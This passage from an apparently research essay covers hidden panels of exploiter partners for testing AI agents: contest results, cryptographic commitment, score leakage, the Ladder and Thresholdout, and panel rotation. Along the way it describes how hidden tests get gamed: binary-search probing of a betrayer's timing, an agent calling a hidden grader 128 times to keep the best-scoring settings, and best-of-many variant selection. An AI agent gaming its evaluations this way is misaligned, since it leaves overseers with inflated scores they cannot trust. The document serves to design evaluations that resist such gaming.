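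The scenarios and the submitted agents are available, so someone could separate these effects by running the final agents on the development scenarios with the same model. Next, they could change only the settings, then only the partners' implementation, and finally add the uncooperative groups. Including a baseline agent in every run would show how much harder each change made the test.

The contest had such a baseline, called the rational agent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, a summary by the organisers, 15 of the 25 entries beat the highest baseline. But Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better than the rational agent, so after months of development most teams had no clear advantage over it on the hidden scenarios.

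The ranking changed when the agents had different partners. After the main test, the organisers had the five best entries and the rational agent play with one another. MegaMind, which had ranked first by Elo rating in the hidden scenarios, came last by the same measure. The contest's eventual winner had ranked fourth. Each agent's partners in this round were other teams' entries, so its developers had no control over the partners' design.

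Two Concordia teams built agents that tried to detect particular players. One agent looked for clones of itself so that it could cooperate with them, and the other looked for colluders and changed its strategy when it found them. They ranked 20th and 23rd among the 26 agents, including the baseline. Recognition seemed to guarantee success in Melting Pot but didn't in Concordia, although two entries are too few to show that it doesn't help.

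Teams also studied the leading agents on the public leaderboard and tried to infer their tactics from their names, so a few teams disguised their own agents' names. Evaluators should give hidden partners neutral labels, because a label like "late betrayer 2" on a results page reveals the partner's archetype.

### Contests in which other entrants are the partners

In two 2026 contests, entrants supply the unfamiliar partners. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026) invited developers to build agents that try to mislead their opponents in two-party negotiations. The competition, known as ANAC, has run since 2010. ACL's call for participation, *GLEE Competition*, describes a contest in which agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live play against other agents and people.

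This arrangement gives the organisers new implementations with little work. Many people build the partners independently, and no developer can inspect all of them beforehand. But the set of partners changes with every contest, so scores from different contests aren't comparable. The set may also include few competent exploiters, and the organisers may not know the facts needed to decide whether a partner lied. A contest for misleading negotiators is therefore more useful to evaluators as a source of partners. They could put its best entries through the acceptance tests, freeze them and keep them hidden.

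### Secrecy and scrutiny

Critics can object that outsiders can't check a secret panel, which might contain a scoring error, an exploiter that doesn't work, or partners chosen to make a rival's agent look bad. Developers also complain that they can't correct a weakness without seeing what caused it.

Evaluators can largely answer both objections by publishing the archetypes and acceptance tests while keeping the implementations secret. Outsiders can then judge whether the tests are reasonable, and developers can build their own partners to the same standard, such as a betrayer that gains at least 8 points from go-by-majority and nothing from tit-for-tat. If developers respond by training agents to resist betrayers in general, the public description has done some good. However, evaluators can no longer use the published archetypes to test how agents handle undisclosed ones, so they need to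 keep at least one archetype secret.

Evaluators also have to be careful about how much detail they publish. Over ten rounds, a betrayer that turns after *m* rounds has a gain of 2*m* − 16 against tit-for-tat. If they report a gain of −6, anyone can work out that the betrayer turns after five rounds. It is safer to publish only whether each partner passed.

An independent party can keep the panel and run the tests. If the developer's own company keeps it, colleagues may share details with the developer, and outsiders have only the company's word that they didn't. The independent party should have no stake in the result and should let a few outside reviewers inspect the partners in confidence.

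If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer could also record every message a hidden partner sends it. The Melting Pot contest avoided this by running submitted agents on the contest's machines. Concordia banned agents from using outside services or databases during the evaluation, and finalists had to share their source code privately with the organisers. An evaluator with the same access could search the code for hard-coded rules that recognise particular partners. When a company won't hand over its model, the holder of the hidden panel may have to settle for a contract that forbids the company to keep or read the messages.

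Committing to the panel in advance prevents the holder from changing it unnoticed after seeing the results. The holder puts the partners, the scoring code, the number of matches and the rule for discarding failed matches into one file. Before testing starts, the holder publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that would be different if even one character of the file changed. After the panel is retired, the holder releases the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing has changed.

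The file should also contain a long random number. Without it, developers who knew everything in the file except the round in which the betrayer turns could compute the string for each possible round and see which one matches the published one. The holder also has to publish only one commitment for each test, because a holder that had committed to twenty panels could later reveal whichever gave the result it wanted.

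Concordia used a simpler form of commitment. Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each type of scenario with the skills they expected it to require, such as persuasion or negotiation, so they couldn't fit the labels to the results afterwards. Designers of an exploiter panel can do the same by stating in advance which archetype each hidden partner represents and which known victim it should defeat.

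A commitment doesn't show that the panel is good, so it can't replace acceptance tests and outside reviewers. It also doesn't give developers the information they need to fix a fault. For a known archetype, the holder can report the size of the loss and provide a public partner that causes a similar loss. If the archetype is undisclosed, developers need at least a description of it. When the weakness is serious and the agent is about to be deployed, the holder should hand over the transcripts at once, even though that partner will no longer be hidden.

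## Replacing panel members over time

A partner stops being secret as soon as developers see its transcripts. A hidden panel also becomes less secret over time, because every score developers receive reveals something about its partners.

As the previous section showed, developers who know everything about a hidden betrayer except when it starts defecting can work out the round from a single exact result of a ten-round match. Reporting only a pass or a fail slows them down but doesn't stop them. They can submit an agent that cooperates for *r* rounds and then defects for good. The betrayer gains from this agent only by defecting before it does, so each result rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Developers need at most four submissions to find the right round among nine.

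Real benchmarks leak information about their hidden tests more slowly, but over many more submissions. *ARC-AGI-1* is a set of puzzles in which AI systems work out the rule behind a few coloured grids. Its organisers used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests and returned about 10,000 scores on them, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Each score revealed very little, but teams could see which changes to their programs raised it. An AI agent can run such a search by itself. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on GLM-5.2 that called the grader for a hidden test 128 times and kept the settings that scored best.

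Transcripts reveal much more than scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Companies that run their own models receive every prompt users send them, and 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025. A small model trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons on a test made from Arena prompts. When the same model was trained on a mixture containing 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Developers who collect a hidden exploiter's messages could train an agent on them in the same way.

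### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also get a misleadingly good score, without learning anything about the partners, by submitting many versions of an agent and picking the one that scores highest. Suppose they submit 50 equally good versions, and each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 50 independent, normally distributed errors averages 2.25 standard deviations, so the top-scoring version will look about 2.25 × 0.02 = 0.045 better than it is. With three versions the overstatement is 0.017, and with 500 it is 0.061. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, perhaps because the versions all face the same partners, the overstatement halves.

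Fresh matches remove the error due to luck in earlier matches, as they do when picking the strongest exploiter. But a version of the agent may also happen to suit these particular partners, and only new partners can remove that advantage.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. To see what a developer could gain from testing several variants, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. These results are better evidence than the paper's simulation. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

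Hidden variants matter less when they are similar. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that a developer who picks the best of 27 related variants needs as large a lead as one who picks the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. Even without correcting for hidden variants, 391 of 394 leads between neighbours on one public leaderboard were not statistically significant.

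The same overstatement arises when many developers submit one agent each, because the top place tends to go to an agent that was lucky as well as good. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this overstatement on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked all 173 models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2 per cent was 0.9 points too high. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. An evaluator can make the same estimate for a panel by resampling its partners, and the error will usually be larger if the panel has far fewer than 500 partners.

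### The Ladder

Contest organisers can limit both problems by giving out less information. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best reported score by more than a step size chosen by the organiser. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. Reported scores are rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.

For a panel, the score could be the exploitation rate, meaning the share of matches in which an exploiter gains from the agent. Lower is better. With a step of 0.05, five submissions might give these results:

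| Submission | Measured rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Since the rate lies between 0 and 1, the reported figure can improve only about 20 times, however many versions developers submit. From every other answer, developers learn only that a version wasn't clearly better. The proof counts every possible history of answers and applies an ordinary error bound to each version that could follow from one of them. Because there are few histories, the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions.

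Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically, requiring an improvement of more than one standard error. In one test, an attacker submits random guesses to a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined guesses look much better than chance, although they are no better than chance on new data. The Ladder's scores showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the same version produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

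### The reusable holdout

The Ladder protects a record of the best score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that checks whether results on public data also hold on hidden data, the holdout. Applied to a panel, it would work like this:

1. Measure the agent on the public panel and the hidden one.
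2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, report the public score.
3. If they differ by more, report the hidden score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the budget is 10. If an agent's exploitation rate is 0.20 on the public panel and 0.22 on the hidden one, its developers get the answer 0.20, which they already knew. They then tune the agent until the rates are 0.10 and 0.24. This time the answer is about 0.24, and the budget falls to 9. The budget lasts a long time if developers' improvements carry over to the hidden panel, but runs out quickly if they overfit.

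Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with random data, on which no predictor can be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst checked 10,000 meaningless attributes against the hidden data and combined 500 of those that seemed predictive. The resulting predictor scored over 63 per cent on the hidden data. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50 per cent. The experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't test the guarantee.

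### What changes when the test items are partners

Both guarantees assume that the hidden items are independent draws from one distribution and that the score is an average over them. A panel has few partners, and many of them are related. Extra matches against the same partners don't strengthen the guarantee, which depends on the number of independent partners. For a Ladder with a step of 0.1, Blum and Hardt's formula shows that about 3,800 independent partners are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the reported rate is within 0.2 of the true rate after ten submissions. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller panel may do well in practice, but designers couldn't rely on the guarantee with any realistic panel.

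Researchers know much less about reusing related items. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer proved in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) that the kind of noise Thresholdout adds still protects against overfitting in some cases where the dependence between items is limited. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) still described the correlated case as far less well understood.

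The agent also has to see its partner's moves and messages, whereas a contest can keep its answer labels secret. Restricting scores is therefore pointless unless the evaluator prevents developers from recording the matches and erases the agent's memory after each match.

Another difference is that a list of labels gets the same score every time, while an agent may do better in a second set of matches through luck. Developers could resubmit an identical agent until it gets a high score by chance, as the two copies on Chatbot Arena show. Fixing the random seeds helps, and the evaluator can return the stored result whenever someone submits the same agent again.

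Finally, evaluators often care about the worst exploiter, and guarantees for averages don't cover a maximum. SparseValidate, another method from Dwork and colleagues, fits better because it answers any yes-or-no question, such as whether any hidden exploiter gains more than 1 point, and limits how many answers can go against the developer. Suppose developers get ten submissions but lose access after a third failure. Before the tenth submission, there are 1 + 9 + 36 = 46 histories with at most two failures. If a weak agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing a fresh panel, the chance that the tenth submission is such an agent and passes is at most 4.6 per cent. This bound holds even if the partners aren't independent, provided that developers learn nothing except the answers.

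### A rotation procedure

Restricting feedback makes a panel last longer, but evaluators still have to replace its members eventually. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Split the hidden panel into one part for feedback during development and another for final decisions. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposed this division after the same hidden puzzles had served both purposes.
2. Limit submissions, for example to three versions per developer in each quarter, and publish every result.
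3. Retire a fixed share of the partners on a schedule, starting with those that have met the most submitted versions.
4. Retire a partner immediately if it leaks.
5. Publish retired partners, with their code and transcripts, so that developers can train against them.
6. Draw replacements from the same archetypes, add newly discovered exploiters, and put all of them through the acceptance tests.

The limit has to apply to organisations, because a developer with several accounts can combine the answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data sufficient for the Ladder to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Publishing every result matters too. Singh and colleagues recommend preventing developers from withdrawing bad scores, and suggest a limit of three private variants at a time.

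A panel could follow a replacement schedule like that of *LiveBench* (2024), a language-model benchmark that replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, or the full set roughly every six months. *LiveBench* also keeps new questions private for their first month. A panel that tests one agent a month can replace its members more slowly than one that tests fifty.

An old betrayer may have leaked to developers if agents suddenly do much better against it than against a newly built one of similar strength. *ClawProBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, advises organisers to retire leaked tasks but keep stable records of them, and to give the leaderboard a new version number when it restarts. A panel needs similar records so that readers know which partners produced an old score.

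Publishing a retired partner can expose others that are still in use. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes two mathematics contests for AI programs in which a gold-medal program in the second reused code from the winner of the first. A system that studied the later program would therefore learn about the earlier one, even if the evaluator had withheld it. Concern about this kind of leakage was one reason MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, stopped accepting new leaderboard submissions. If betrayers share a prompt template or a script, the evaluator should retire them together.

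Training on published partners may also teach an agent the panel's general style. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle, although its prompt didn't explain which number stood for which colour. They concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of similar data, but they couldn't measure how much this had helped. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that designers now have to make private tasks differ in kind from all public examples.

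Exploiter panels need to follow this advice only in part. Replacements for published archetypes need new wording, code and settings, so that testers can see whether training on the retired partners has made agents safer in general. Only the undisclosed archetypes should be fundamentally different from anything published.

### Linking old and new panels

Replacing partners makes scores hard to compare. Suppose an agent had an exploitation rate of 0.20 on last year's panel, and its successor has a rate of 0.32 on this year's. The successor may be worse, or the panel may be harder. To find out, the evaluator runs the frozen reference agents on both panels. If their average rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the harder panel accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.12 difference between the two agents. The remaining 0.02 could be due to the successor.

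Even that 0.02 difference may be noise. If the standard error is 0.03 for the rise and 0.02 for the panel's effect, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.036. Evaluators can estimate such errors by resampling at each level where the results vary. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts when it analyses the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The equivalent levels for a panel would be archetypes, partners and matches.

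Subtracting the same number from every score works only if the new panel is harder by about the same amount for every agent. A small change to one partner can break this assumption. The table shows the exploiter's gain over ten rounds when the evaluator replaces a betrayer that turns after five rounds with one that turns after three.

| Reference agent | Turns after five rounds | Turns after three rounds | Change |
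|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Tit-for-tat | −6 | −10 | −4 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Go-by-majority | 10 | 2 | −8 |

Although the new betrayer gains 3 less than the old one on average, and so looks easier to resist, it gains more against a newcomer that always cooperates (14 instead of 10). Correcting for the average change would raise that gain from 14 to 17, when it should be lowered to 10 for comparison with the old panel.

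Real tests show similar differences. METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). Its estimates fell by 57 and 35 per cent for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. Random variation and new testing software may explain part of these changes, and the estimates have wide error ranges. Still, a correction based on GPT-4 alone would have moved GPT-5's score in the wrong direction. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which uses school examination questions, five models scored higher on older questions than on newer ones, by amounts ranging from 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

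The reference agents should therefore include some that resemble the newcomer in strength and behaviour. If their rates change by widely different amounts, the evaluator should report the scores on the two panels separately. An agent that every exploiter already beats is useless as a reference, because its rate can't rise when the panel gets harder.

The correction also fails if developers tuned the earlier agent to the old panel. If that agent's rate of 0.20 was partly due to tuning and its rate on the new panel would be 0.35, then the newcomer's 0.32 is an improvement, although the corrected scores suggest a slight decline. The reference agents' scores don't show this because nobody tuned those agents to the old panel. Evaluators should run the earlier agent on the new panel whenever they have access to it. METR couldn't do this for some older models that were no longer publicly available,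 which is a reason to use reference agents whose weights the evaluator holds.

Relying on old results for a missing agent can distort the other scores too. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of four models in which the mix of tasks changed halfway through. When one model left before the change, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when all four stayed.

### Full replacement, partial rotation or random generation

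Evaluators can replace the whole panel at once, replace part of it at regular intervals, or generate new partners at random for every test.

| Method | Cost | Comparability | Resistance to tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | High, because evaluators build and check every partner at once | Poor, because only reference agents link the panels | Strong at first, then weaker until the next replacement |
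| Partial rotation | Moderate but regular | Good, because most partners stay the same | Moderate, because older partners stay in use |
| Random generation | High to build the generator, then low for each partner | Good on average, but different draws add noise | Strong against memorising partners, weak against learning the generator's habits |

*ARC-AGI-3* shows how much work full replacement can take. The organisers set up a game studio, wrote their own game engine and tested the new games on people. Replacing the whole panel makes sense after a serious leak, or when the deployment has changed so much that the old threats no longer matter, but it would be excessive if only one betrayer had been exposed.

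Replacing only some partners at a time also lets evaluators compare two agents on the partners that both panels share. Developers have had the most chance to learn how those partners behave, so evaluators can use the new partners as a check. If a newer agent beats its predecessor only against the shared partners, its developers have probably tuned it to them.

Generating random partners takes little effort once the generator works, but chance differences between draws can be larger than the difference between two agents. If exploitation rates vary between partners with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 25 random partners has a standard error of 0.04, and the difference between two agents tested on separate draws has a standard error of about 0.057. Testing every agent on the same draw (pairing) removes much of this noise. The evaluator also has to check a sample of the generated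 partners, since nobody can inspect all of them.

*Continual-ARC* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, keeps a private set of rules frozen so that results stay comparable, but randomly generates new examples of each rule for every test. An exploiter panel could likewise keep its archetypes and their acceptance tests fixed for a year while using new wordings and settings in each round. The panel would still need partial rotation, because developers can eventually learn the underlying scripts from the results.
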